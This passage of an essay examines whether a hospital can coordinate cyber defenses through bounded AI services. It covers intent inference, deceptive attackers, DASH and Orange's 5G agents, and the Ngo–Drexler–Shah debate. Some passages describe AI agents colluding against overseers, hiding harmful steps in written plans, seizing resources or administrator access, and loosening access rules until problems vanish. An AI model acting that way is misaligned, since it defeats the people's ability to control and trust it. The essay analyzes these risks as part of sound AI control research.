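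A better recognizer would need to know about criminal markets, hospital engineering and the reasons people seek revenge. Section 21 of Drexler's report uses translation to argue that such broad knowledge doesn't make a task less bounded. Translation systems stay on task without a formal definition of translation because their training data, objective and resource limits define the task implicitly. By analogy, a recognizer could learn from everything ever written about crime and still only return a list of probabilities. Drexler argues that the danger depends on how a system applies its knowledge. The same understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximized profit without constraint.

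Drexler calls the range of tasks that could work like translation "an open question". One important difference between translation and intent inference is that a sentence stays the same while someone translates it, whereas an intruder who expects to be watched may act differently.

### Tests of language models

A hospital that wanted a recognizer with broad knowledge would probably use a language model. Recent tests have mostly measured whether models can reconstruct what an attacker did, which is a necessary step toward working out why they did it.

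*DiagChain* (Liu, Han et al., 2026) tested models on 69 scenarios based on recorded attacks, with different amounts of irrelevant activity mixed in. Each model searched the logs and rebuilt the attack as an ordered series of steps, citing evidence for each. The best of six configurations succeeded on 39.6% of the 849 steps. Smaller models often failed to use evidence they had already found, while larger ones had more trouble putting it in order. The order matters for inferring intent because an intruder who changes bank details and then explores the ventilation system looks more like a thief than one who does these in the opposite order. The test included GPT-5.5, and newer models will probably do better.

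*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 450 cases, with an average of 531,000 characters of logs each and no hints about the attack. It reports that advanced systems of several cooperating models "still struggle". Most of the cases are simpler than the hospital attack, since 318 involve a single step and only 10 are in the hardest group. To improve the results, Chen and colleagues added an agent that carries out the suspected attack steps in an isolated copy of a network to see whether they would work. The system can then test its explanation by acting, without affecting real equipment or alerting the intruder.

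A defense also has to infer the attacker's intent before the attack is over. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested models on matching low-level computer activity to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods. The best model had the right technique among its top five guesses 66.57% of the time, and it lost little accuracy when the attack was cut short. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), a model checks its guess about the attacker's tactic by predicting which alerts that tactic should trigger, then revises the guess if the observed alerts are different. The attacker cannot notice this check, because it uses only data the model would have received anyway.

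These results provide less evidence about motive. A thief, a saboteur and an extortionist may all use the same technique to map a network, so correctly identifying the technique wouldn't distinguish between them. Unusual aims could be especially hard to recognize, since *AttackSeqBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attack sequences, suggests that models struggle more with techniques from rarely observed tactics. The tests on recorded logs also use past attacks, so the attackers can't respond to the model's conclusions.

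### Attackers who mislead the observer

Researchers have studied how to defeat goal recognition with deceptive planners, which predict what an observer would infer from each possible action and choose actions that lead to the wrong inference. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) distinguishes two types of deception: exaggeration, which means acting as though pursuing a decoy goal, and ambiguity, which means keeping several goals plausible for as long as possible.

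A saboteur could use exaggeration against the hospital by changing some bank details before touching the ventilation. If this takes a saboteur 3 extra steps but saves a thief 3, reversing the earlier calculation lowers the estimated chance of sabotage from 10% to about 0.5%. The saboteur has exploited the assumption that people prefer plans with fewer steps. A thief could similarly map the ventilation to draw the staff away from the payments.

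Deception has limits, however. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes earlier work that calls an action deceptive if it leaves the real goal looking no more likely than some other goal. By this definition, every path has a "last deceptive point", and deception stops being worthwhile close enough to the goal. Extra steps taken to deceive also give the hospital more chances to notice the intruder. But these limits may not help much if the last deceptive point comes two commands before the air pressure changes.

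An attacker can also deceive by exploiting gaps in what the observer sees. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) considers observers to whom different actions can look the same. In its adversarial version, the attacker chooses a plan whose observations stay consistent with several goals to the end, so the observer can't tell which goal is real. A ventilation log that records a login but not the commands that followed would help an intruder hide their goal in this way.

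The hospital could add "sabotage disguised as fraud" to its list of the intruder's possible goals, but the intruder could anticipate this and choose a different disguise. Steinberg's model allows for such reasoning by letting one side's beliefs include the other's, so that the hospital estimates what the intruder thinks the hospital believes. This nesting can continue indefinitely. The task stays bounded if the hospital stops after two or three levels and accepts that someone may outthink it. It could instead act and see how the intruder reacts.

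### Probing the attacker

*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) describes an observer that acts in order to learn. Most earlier methods assumed that the observer could watch continuously without giving anything up. Because looking takes something away from other work, the paper combines goal recognition with the observer's other tasks and looks for the best balance. A recognizer in a hospital would therefore have to weigh the value of a better estimate against everything else the hospital needs.

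Suppose the hospital puts the chance of sabotage at 69% and slows the intruder's connection to the ventilation controls. If a saboteur would persist 90% of the time and a thief 20% (both figures are invented), the chance of sabotage rises to 91% when the intruder persists and falls to 22% when they give up. But an intruder who recognized the test could give up on purpose, or could hurry to do the damage before losing access.

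The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to use such reactions on a much larger scale in its COMPASS program, which DARPA's *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios* lists as complete. COMPASS dealt with "gray zone" conflict, in which states and armed groups pursue their aims through cyberattacks, propaganda and other means short of open war. DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018) said the software would clarify enemy intent "by gauging an adversary's responses to various stimuli" and would identify the stimuli likely to reveal the most. The announcement acknowledged that adversaries might plant signals to create ambiguity.

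*Human / Machine partnership in complex situations* (Barlos, 2019), a set of slides by the program's manager, shows how this was meant to work. The software builds a graph that links an adversary's suspected goals to subgoals, actions and evidence. Analysts can change the probabilities or add their own hypotheses. The graph then guides the choice of probes, to gain the most information with the fewest resources.

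Sandia National Laboratories evaluated software from four teams in a simulated city of about 500,000 people. The teams had to identify hostile actors' goals and strategies (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020, *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment*). Their probes included watching a building, surveying residents and setting up a decoy computer system. The teams could also break equipment, remove supplies or run social media campaigns, although in the simulation these were mainly the adversaries' actions.

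Three of the four teams met the program's numerical criteria for accuracy and precision, but the probes did not tend to improve the hypotheses. Kelic and colleagues attribute this to the short time the teams had to learn the simulator and say the result doesn't count against probing in general. The adversaries also followed scripts, so a probe may have had little chance of provoking a revealing reaction. Even so, the software did not detect that its probes were achieving little, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to judge whether the information from a probe is worth obtaining.

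Passive observation did little better. One measure improved over time for some teams, but otherwise Kelic and colleagues found no evidence that watching the city led to better hypotheses. They suggest the software may have relied too heavily on the background information it received at the start. If so, the teams' good scores reflect that information more than the software's ability to infer intent.

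COMPASS left the final judgment to people. Staff at US Indo-Pacific Command tried the prototypes for three days in December 2019, and the software generated hypotheses about four simulated actors for them to evaluate (DARPA, 2020). DARPA gave no scores. Roff (2018) had doubted that leaving the judgment to people would work, because they might be unable to resolve ambiguities in the output of an opaque system that processes so much data. Roff also objected that the program assumed rational adversaries and excluded theories of bias and misjudgment. The same objection applies to any recognizer built on the assumption that intruders choose efficient plans, since some intruders are confused, careless or curious.

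### What probing adds

Passive inference has two of the six marks of a general agent. It has breadth because it draws on knowledge of human motives and of every domain the intruder might enter. It has some persistence because it carries its hypotheses from one action to the next, though it can discard them when the case closes. It doesn't need an open-ended goal, initiative, authority or the freedom to change its own methods. Hans (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, envisions models that continuously infer attackers' strategies so that defenses can adapt in real time. That would be an ongoing task, but a hospital could still assign the inference part one case at a time.

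Probing gives the system more authority, because it lets the system change real equipment to influence a person's behavior. It adds initiative if the system chooses its own tests, and it requires more persistence, because the system must wait for a reaction and remember what it was testing. It may also require adaptation, since an intruder who has recognized one test will probably be ready for it next time. The hospital could give the system a fixed list of tests to keep it from inventing new ones, but an intruder might then learn the list over time.

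Operators can keep probing from becoming an open-ended goal by limiting the number of probes and the time spent on them, as they can for a shared picture's queries. Without such limits, a system told to find out what the intruder wants could keep probing for as long as the intruder keeps changing plans in response. The system could also just recommend probes, as COMPASS did, and leave the staff to carry them out. But a hospital can't avoid probing altogether, because any response to the attack may provoke a reaction. If the staff freeze a payment and the intruder immediately turns to the ventilation, the staff have learned something about the intruder's intent, even if they didn't mean to test it.

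## Planning a response as a bounded task

Once the hospital has an estimate of what the intruder wants, a person or system has to choose the responses and their order. The order matters because locking the account first may prompt a saboteur to hurry, while cutting the link to the building controls first may leave the engineers unable to monitor an isolation room. A hospital can coordinate its defenses without giving any system an open-ended goal, although planning seems the function in the chain most likely to need one, because a good plan spans every domain and has to change as the attack does. People can write the plan in advance, a program can calculate one and stop, or the hospital can have different systems and people propose, choose and execute the plan.

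### Playbooks that link domains

A playbook is a response that people agree on in advance, to be used when stated conditions are met. One of the hospital's playbooks might freeze large payments for an hour after a suspicious password reset. Suppose the help desk resets a finance employee's password for a caller who refused a callback. The account defense reports the reset, and the playbook software finds that it meets the condition. The software then has the payment defense hold every payment over $50,000 and alerts the finance director, who can release a payment or extend the freeze. If the director does nothing, the freeze ends after an hour.

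This closes the gap between accounts and payments without requiring an estimate of the intruder's goal. The software has a bounded task and doesn't plan during the attack, because people planned the response beforehand.

The condition that triggers the freeze has to be narrow. If the help desk resets 30 passwords at random times over a ten-hour day and every reset triggers the freeze, large payments will be on hold about 95% of the time. If only one reset a day is suspicious enough to trigger it, the figure falls to about 10%. But a narrow condition misses an intruder who passes the identity check without arousing suspicion, as the caller in the original example did.

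An intruder who knows the playbook has other ways around it. They can wait 61 minutes or divide one large payment into several small ones. They could also call the help desk repeatedly to keep payments frozen on payday, so that the defense itself causes the damage. Keeping the playbook secret helps, but anyone who has had a payment held learns something about the rule.

A playbook also covers only what its authors foresaw, and this one does nothing about the ventilation. If each of three domains had 20 kinds of warning sign, there would be 1,200 cross-domain pairs and 8,000 combinations of one sign from each domain. Nobody could write and rehearse a response to every one. Playbooks can also conflict. One might lock a suspicious account immediately while another keeps it open so that staff can watch the intruder. The hospital can rank its playbooks and add a default, such as calling the duty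 manager when no playbook applies, but that leaves the hardest cases to a person.

### Stackelberg security games

A program can calculate a response that nobody wrote in advance. The best-known examples in security use a Stackelberg game, a model in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The defender commits first, because attackers can often watch patrols for weeks and exploit any fixed pattern. The defender therefore commits only to probabilities and draws each day's schedule at random from them.

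Suppose the hospital has two targets, the ventilation and the payment system, and one night-shift analyst to guard them. A successful attack would cause 10 units of harm on the ventilation or 4 on the payment system. The analyst can watch only one closely at a time. An attack on the watched system fails, and an attack on the other succeeds. If the analyst watches the ventilation for a fraction *p* of the time and the payment system the rest of the time, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on the ventilation and 4*p* from an attack on the payment system. The intruder knows *p* and attacks the target with the larger expected loss.

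| Time spent watching the ventilation | Expected loss, ventilation attacked | Expected loss, payments attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/7 (about 71%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Splitting the time evenly gives a larger worst-case loss than ignoring the payment system altogether. The best schedule makes the two losses equal, which happens when 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so *p* is 5/7. The intruder would attack the ventilation if it got less time than this, and the payments if it got more.

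People supply the targets, their values and the number of guards. The program calculates the probabilities, uses them to draw a random schedule, and stops. It doesn't need an open-ended goal, or any authority if a supervisor issues the schedule.

Security agencies have used such programs for years. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), Los Angeles International Airport began using one called ARMOR in 2007 to randomize checkpoints on its entry roads and dog patrol routes in its terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which has too few marshals to cover every flight, adopted a related system in 2009. The Coast Guard uses another, PROTECT, to randomize its patrols at ports including Boston, New York and Los Angeles.

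The evidence that these schedules improve security is thinner. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), written by developers of the systems, says that the Coast Guard's evaluation found its patrols less predictable with PROTECT. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port after adopting it, with no additional resources. The patrols may have been catching more, or illicit activity may have increased. *Human-Agent Decision-making* says that only one system in this family, a scheduler for patrols on public transit, had gone through a field evaluation with controlled experiments.

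The method can fail if the intruder knows more than the model assumes. Someone watching an airport from outside might learn how often each checkpoint operates without learning today's schedule. But an intruder inside the hospital's network could read the analyst's roster and always attack the unwatched system. The expected loss from the 5/7 schedule would then be 5.7, while watching the ventilation every night would keep it at 4. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reported that successful uses of game theory in cybersecurity were difficult to identify, though it noted that companies may not publish theirs.

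Another problem is that some attackers don't choose the best target. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a paper describing PROTECT as based on "quantal response," a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The hospital would have few past attacks from which to estimate how strong that tendency is, as with β in Ramírez and Geffner's method.

The values can also be wrong. If missing a payroll would do so much harm that the payment system should be valued at 9, the 5/7 schedule has a worst case of 6.4, compared with 5 for the even split. The program can't detect this mistake, because the values come from outside the calculation. The hospital can change the values during an attack and run the program again, and each run is still a bounded task. But a program that revised the values by itself would need its own measure of what matters to the hospital, which is close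 to having an open-ended goal.

### Drexler's open agency model

Playbooks and security games work from a fixed list of responses. A language model can propose responses that aren't on any list, which makes it more useful in an unfamiliar attack but also harder to control. In 2023 Drexler proposed organizing such systems under the open agency model. In this model, several generative models propose plans, other models criticize them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan as tasks with schedules and budgets. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later restatement, leaves the choice of plan to people, while AI systems point out problems and trade-offs. After the plan has run, an assessment of the results can lead to a revised plan.

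At the hospital, the shared picture might link the password reset, the bank change and the ventilation login at ten past four. Three models then get one minute to propose a response:

- Lock the account, then freeze the payment.
- Switch the isolation rooms to local control, cut the link to the finance network, and only then lock the account.
- Leave the account open and steer the intruder toward a decoy.

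A critic points out that locking an account may not end an open session, so the first plan could leave the intruder connected to the ventilation. The duty manager picks the plan that begins with local control. The building defense's task is to switch six rooms within two minutes, and another system checks that their pressure holds. The models that propose plans must leave issuing commands to other systems, which can't choose the plan.

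Drexler argues that this arrangement avoids a classic worry about advanced AI. A system with an open-ended goal may try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help with almost any such goal. Neither is of much use to a system that only has to hold a payment for four hours. The argument doesn't depend on the systems being weak, because Drexler separates them by role rather than by ability. A hospital could use an extremely capable model for every role.

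A hospital can also give a single agent a deadline and a budget, so a task can be bounded without separating the roles. Separating them helps in another way, because the planner has to write its plan down for another system to carry out, and people or software can inspect it before anything happens. A single agent might not reveal its plan. The written plan can still mislead if the planner includes a harmful step and gives an innocent reason for it.

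The systems might also collude against the people they serve. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that practical designs make collusion harder, because they give competing planners, critics and monitors opposing roles, train them differently and restrict their communication. These measures address deliberate collusion better than shared mistakes. If the planners and critics all come from one developer, they may all overlook the same flaw, just as one faulty update could set off all three of the hospital's alerts. Drexler's recommendation to use diverse systems would help if the hospital can buy models that really differ.

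The choice between plans is another weak point. When the duty manager picks one of eight plans, the system gets three bits of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers. A plan may contain hundreds of details, and the planners decide everything the choice doesn't settle. The duty manager could have more influence by sending plans back with comments, but each round takes time.

Drexler's own examples suggest that time is the main difficulty. He thinks open agencies suit large projects such as building a factory, which need many skills over a long period, but accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for a narrow task that requires fast decisions, such as driving. Responding to the hospital attack requires both many skills and great speed. A unified planner might do better because it has no handovers between roles, but that depends partly on how much of the work the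 separate systems can speed up.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested how quickly AI can propose plans for people to choose from. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams have up to two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who coordinate aircraft and weapons. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat. Each of the three sprints in 2025 dealt with a single decision.

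For DASH-1, in April 2025, four companies and a military team built tools to identify which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something in the battlespace, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with similar error rates. The battle managers worked without the tools first and then tried similar scenarios with them, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

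In July, DASH-2 moved on to matching an identified target with the best available weapon system. Six companies and a military team took part. Accounts of the results differ. The official account is the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the program, gave further figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who also worked on the program, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

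| Account of DASH-2 | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | On par with people |
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | 16 times as fast as people | 30 times as many | Error rates similar to people's |
| General Claude, in Breaking Defense | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 for people | Not all viable |

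The speed figures can't all describe the same measurement. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold improvement, not a 16-fold one, and *Breaking Defense* calculated a 400-fold improvement by comparing plans per second. A battle manager told *DefenseScoop* that the process took about 10 minutes without AI, which gives another ratio. General Claude described the output as detailed courses of action, so he may have been timing a larger task than matching weapons to targets.

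The accounts of quality are easier to reconcile, because software can make as many errors as people and still produce many bad plans. Even the official account says that adjusting one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (Blumenstein, 2025), another official article, quotes General Claude as saying that some plans were viable and some weren't. Claude expected the share of viable plans to rise with more time for coding and testing.

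In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan can look sensible to anyone who doesn't check the forecast. A similar mistake at the hospital might be a plan to cut the network link on a night when an engineer is using it to repair a fan.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, as with the algorithm that needed adjusting, each problem would have about 90 invalid solutions. The tools ranked their suggestions, which helps reviewers but does not establish that they can properly review so many.

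DASH-3, held in the fall of 2025, required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refueling, routes and timing. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

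This comparison sets the best machine result beside typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, and picking the best one afterward would favor the machines even if the average tool were no better than the average person. A fairer comparison would use the typical tool or the best human crew, but Henley reports neither.

Ohlund described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the battle managers' normal training and put the managers under stress. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, which the people sometimes forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the 97% partly reflects human preparation. Ohlund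 said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

Because the simulation couldn't fully include weather, the organizers also added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the tools had overcome errors like the one involving the infrared weapon in cloud. Still, under these conditions at least one tool was much faster and much more reliable than trained people, and its task ended when it delivered the plans.

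The Air Force has since joined the separate functions. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, one tool identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the full plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a government-built program, the orchestrator, that passed data between tools from different companies. The combined system coordinates across air, space, cyber, sea and land, but the orchestrator doesn't decide what the tools are for. Ohlund explains in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so the software prepares options for the commander who does.

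One captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when *DefenseScoop* reported on MASH, and Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later sprint, gives no new figures for viability. The available evidence therefore supports the claim that bounded tools can be chained, but does not yet show how errors add up along the chain. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the final plan would be right only 73% of the time.

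### Who holds authority in a 5G security system

The Air Force tools leave the action to people, but a security system at the telecommunications company Orange carries out some plans automatically. It protects a 5G core, the central systems of a mobile phone network. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes it as in production, while CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), an article by the Orange security architect Willem Berroubache, says it was still being developed and rolled out.

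A conventional statistical filter first discards routine activity so that the slower language models don't have to examine every event. A triage agent classifies what remains. If the pattern is new, one agent writes a rule to detect it in future and another proposes a way to contain it. Neither can carry out its proposal. A reviewer agent submits both proposals to a set of rules written in ordinary code, which returns one of three results: execute, reject or send to a human analyst. The process usually takes a few seconds.

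In the sample rules that *InfoQ* published, the system may isolate a component automatically only if the action would affect at most 0.2% of customer traffic and the proposing agent's confidence is at least 0.9. The action must also be reversible, and the component must not be on a list of sensitive equipment. Cases that fit no rule go to an analyst. A separate check can still block an approved action if its technical form breaks the platform's security rules.

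Coded rules therefore determine the outcome of routine cases, and the security team writes and can change those rules. Analysts decide the cases that the rules send to them. The language model in the reviewer has little discretion, because Berroubache distrusts safety rules that exist only in a model's instructions. Code always returns the same result for the same input, and engineers can test it before using it.

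The weak point is the input to the approval decision, because the agent that proposes an action also estimates how much traffic it would affect and its own confidence. An overconfident agent can therefore get a bad action approved. The hospital would have the same problem if the model proposing to cut a network link also estimated the effect on patients. The hospital could have a separate system make that estimate, just as a reviewer in the 5G system already checks whether a configuration change is valid.

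Both articles say that an action affecting too much traffic goes to a human analyst, but the sample code rejects it outright. In a severe attack, the only effective response might be a disruptive one, and the published code would reject it without asking an analyst.

A bounded task can still go wrong if the agent chooses a bad method. *InfoQ* warns that agents asked to fix a connection problem commonly loosen the access rules until the problem disappears, which lets in traffic that should be kept out. The extra check blocks one version of this, an access rule with an empty list of permitted sources, which the software treats as permission for everyone. As published, the check would miss a rule whose single listed source covers every address.

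*InfoQ* reports that the system cut the average times to detect and respond to incidents by about 40% each and generated more than 80 detection rules. People now spend about 15 minutes on a new rule instead of three hours. These are the operator's internal figures, and they don't show how often the reviewer approved something it should have stopped. *InfoQ* considers the design unsafe for any organization that can't maintain the reviewer's rules.

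The system's rules are easier to write because it coordinates many agents within one domain, where "share of customer traffic" is a reasonable measure of harm for almost everything it might do. A hospital has no common unit for a delayed payment and a loss of air pressure, so its staff would have to decide how to compare them, just as they had to choose the values of 10 and 4 in the security game. They could instead set separate limits for each domain, but they would still have to decide which domain takes priority when protecting one means disrupting another.

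## When coordination seems to need an open-ended planner

Playbooks, security games and Drexler's open agency model all let a hospital coordinate its defenses through bounded tasks. Critics of the services model doubt that such arrangements can keep up with a single system that does everything. They also think the coordinating system may develop its own goals. If they are right, a hospital can close the gaps between its defenses only by creating a general agent, either deliberately or gradually and unintentionally.

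### Ngo's overseer

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that even if every one of Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is bounded and good at its job, something still has to combine the services when a new kind of task comes up. He calls this the overseer.

The overseer needs a broad understanding of the world to work out what each service can contribute to an unfamiliar problem. It probably also needs to be trained on long episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a system, and short episodes give a system no incentive to plan beyond them. A translation service can finish an episode with each text, but an overseer has to carry out complex plans and monitor the results, which may take months.

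Training of this kind might give the overseer goals, though Ngo doesn't claim that it must. His claim is that an overseer with goals could be dangerous, because it could use the services for its own ends. At the hospital, the overseer could lock accounts, hold payments and isolate rooms. If its training had rewarded fewer incidents, it might keep as many accounts locked as the staff would tolerate.

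Ngo sums up the objection as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. If the hospital's payment defense only flags odd transfers, the overseer has to do nearly all the work of understanding an attack. If the payment defense can investigate a fraud, phone the bank and trace the money, the overseer has less to do, but the payment defense is close to being an agent itself. The dilemma would be much weaker if some services were strong enough to combine and still limited enough to test. The agents in Orange's 5G system may be examples, although they all work in one domain.

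Ngo also argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks. While writing the post, Ngo had to keep in mind a changing impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would have shared that impression. A system can have modules, but Ngo expects one that learns its own internal divisions to outperform one whose modules people have to specify or understand. Investigating an intrusion is similar in some ways to writing the post, because an analyst's idea of who the intruder is affects how they read each log entry, and each entry can change that idea.

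The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition also favors agents. A tool AI only computes or advises, and people approve and carry out every action. An agent AI acts on its own and learns from the results, including how to learn better. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent, efficient and valuable, so a hospital that kept its system advisory would lose time waiting for approval, and the system would miss the chance to learn by trying things.

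*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, the tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most useful one. The best plan may therefore put the tool in charge. A hospital's planning service could recommend this during an attack just because it had correctly estimated how slow the staff were, even if it had no desire for power.

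### Surprises, long campaigns and unlisted responses

Suppose an intruder gets into the hospital's scheduling system and changes the engineers' shifts so that nobody who can repair the ventilation is on site on Saturday night. The intruder then lowers the fan speed in the isolation rooms. No playbook connects shift schedules with air pressure, because nobody thought of schedules as a security matter.

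Spotting the connection takes general knowledge of how hospitals work, so Ngo is right that a coordinator needs breadth. But the hospital could give a language model a bounded task. Once an hour, the model could spend up to two minutes searching the shared picture for combinations of events that might endanger patients, report what it found and stop. The hospital can set the time limit and the form of the report without foreseeing the attack.

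The planner's time limit is harder to keep when a campaign lasts for months. An intruder might steal a login in January, read email until March and redirect a payment in June. The hospital can keep a record of the case in a file outside the planner, and each day's planner can read and update it.

Some good plans look bad over any short period, however. Suppose the staff could watch the stolen account for eight weeks to find the intruder's other ways in. Watching would do 8 units of harm, 1 each week, and have a 40% chance of preventing an attack that would do 50, so the expected benefit is 20 units. A planner that counted only the current week would count 1 unit of harm and no benefit, so it would lock the account every time. The hospital would need to issue an eight-week task that allows up to 8 units of harm. That is a long episode, as Ngo predicted, but it still has an end. If nobody can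 tell how long the campaign will last, repeated extensions could leave the task with no real time limit.

The best response may also be missing from the list of permitted actions, but a planner can partly make up for this by combining listed actions in new ways. Thirty permitted actions allow 24.3 million sequences of five, so the planner can devise a response that nobody thought of from actions that people have approved. But actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. Closing a damper and slowing a fan may each be safe, while doing both might reverse the airflow in an isolation room. The hospital would therefore have to limit effects as well as actions, for instance by setting a minimum pressure difference.

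Some responses would still fall outside the listed actions, such as moving patients to another ward or asking an insurer to hold its payments. The planner could suggest these and leave the decision to a person. If the hospital instead lets the system find and use any means, the hospital gives up one of the main limits that make a task bounded.

### A common measure of harm

Trade-offs between domains are harder to deal with. Suppose the staff suspect that an intruder is about to steal $400,000 and put the chance at 30%. They could prevent the theft by shutting down the finance network, which would save $120,000 on average. But the network also carries traffic for the building controls, so shutting it down would leave the engineers unable to monitor the isolation rooms remotely. Suppose this adds a 5% chance that a patient catches an infection. If *H* is the amount the hospital would pay to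 avoid one infection, the shutdown is worthwhile when

0.05 × *H* < $120,000, or *H* < $2.4 million.

A hospital that set *H* at $1 million would shut down the network, and one that set it at $5 million would leave it running and risk the money. More information about the attack could change the probabilities, but it couldn't determine *H*.

No specialized defense needed such a figure when it worked alone, because the payment defense could measure dollars and the building defense could measure minutes outside the pressure limits. Joining them requires a way to convert minutes into dollars, even if nobody writes one down. Any planner that weighs expected losses and chooses the shutdown has in effect set *H* below $2.4 million.

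The hospital could try to avoid the problem by ranking patient safety above money. Followed strictly, that rule would forbid the shutdown even if the shutdown added only a one-in-a-billion chance of infection. Theft can also hurt patients indirectly, such as by delaying a drug purchase. The hospital could make the ranking workable by ignoring risks to patients below some threshold, but the threshold would act as a rough exchange rate between safety and money.

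A planner can use a common measure of harm without having an open-ended goal. For example, it could compare five possible responses by the harm expected over the next ten minutes, return the best one and stop. But a common measure weakens one reason to think that joined services differ from a utility maximizer. In the services model, separate systems can compete with and criticize one another, and they don't have to rank outcomes on a single scale. A planner with a common measure has such a scale, so it differs from a system with the open-ended goal of minimizing harm to the hospital mainly in the limits on its task.

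The measure will also leave things out. If it omits privacy, the planner won't rate a plan any lower for searching every employee's mailbox. A payment defense with the same omission could do less damage because it has no access to the mailboxes.

### Replies from Drexler and Shah

A defender of Drexler's model could reply that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services, like the separate planners and critics of an open agency. Ngo anticipated this reply and thought the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

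Drexler thinks a system of specialized services would compete well with a general agent. He argues that the agent seems simpler and better integrated only because its workings are hidden, and that whatever mechanism connects skills inside it could also connect separate services. He also expects most pairs of skills, such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek, to need few direct connections. That seems right for a hospital on an ordinary day, when payments and ventilation have little to do with each other. During an attack, though, the intruder creates connections between them, and may choose ones that the designers left out.

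Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, defended part of the services model by arguing that a service can be fully rational about a bounded goal. This fits Drexler's point that a short task leaves little use for extra resources. When Ngo asked whether such a service would seize extra resources if they helped with its task, Shah said it would, but the hope was that no service could seize and use very much within its time limit.

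This hope is weaker in a computer network than in most other places. A planner with administrator rights could give itself access to every system in the hospital within seconds, and that access might help it stop the intruder. A short time limit would do little to prevent this, so the hospital would have to rely on limiting the planner's authority.

Shah also suggested dividing a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Each has a bounded task, although together they could pursue a distant goal. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that the plan could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted the point. The dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the planner, and Shah expected this to make them easier to deal with but couldn't fully explain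 why.

Shah agreed with the critics that unified agents seem to perform better. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah expected structured collections of services to be the first to handle the most complex tasks, and unified systems to replace them as data and computing power grew. But Shah limited this prediction to situations similar to those in training, and expected structured systems to cope better in unfamiliar ones. This exception matters for security because attackers can look for situations that the defense's training didn't cover.

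### Attacks that are both broad and fast

Drexler assigns broad, slow projects to open agencies and narrow, fast ones to single agents, but this division does not cover an attack that is both broad and fast.

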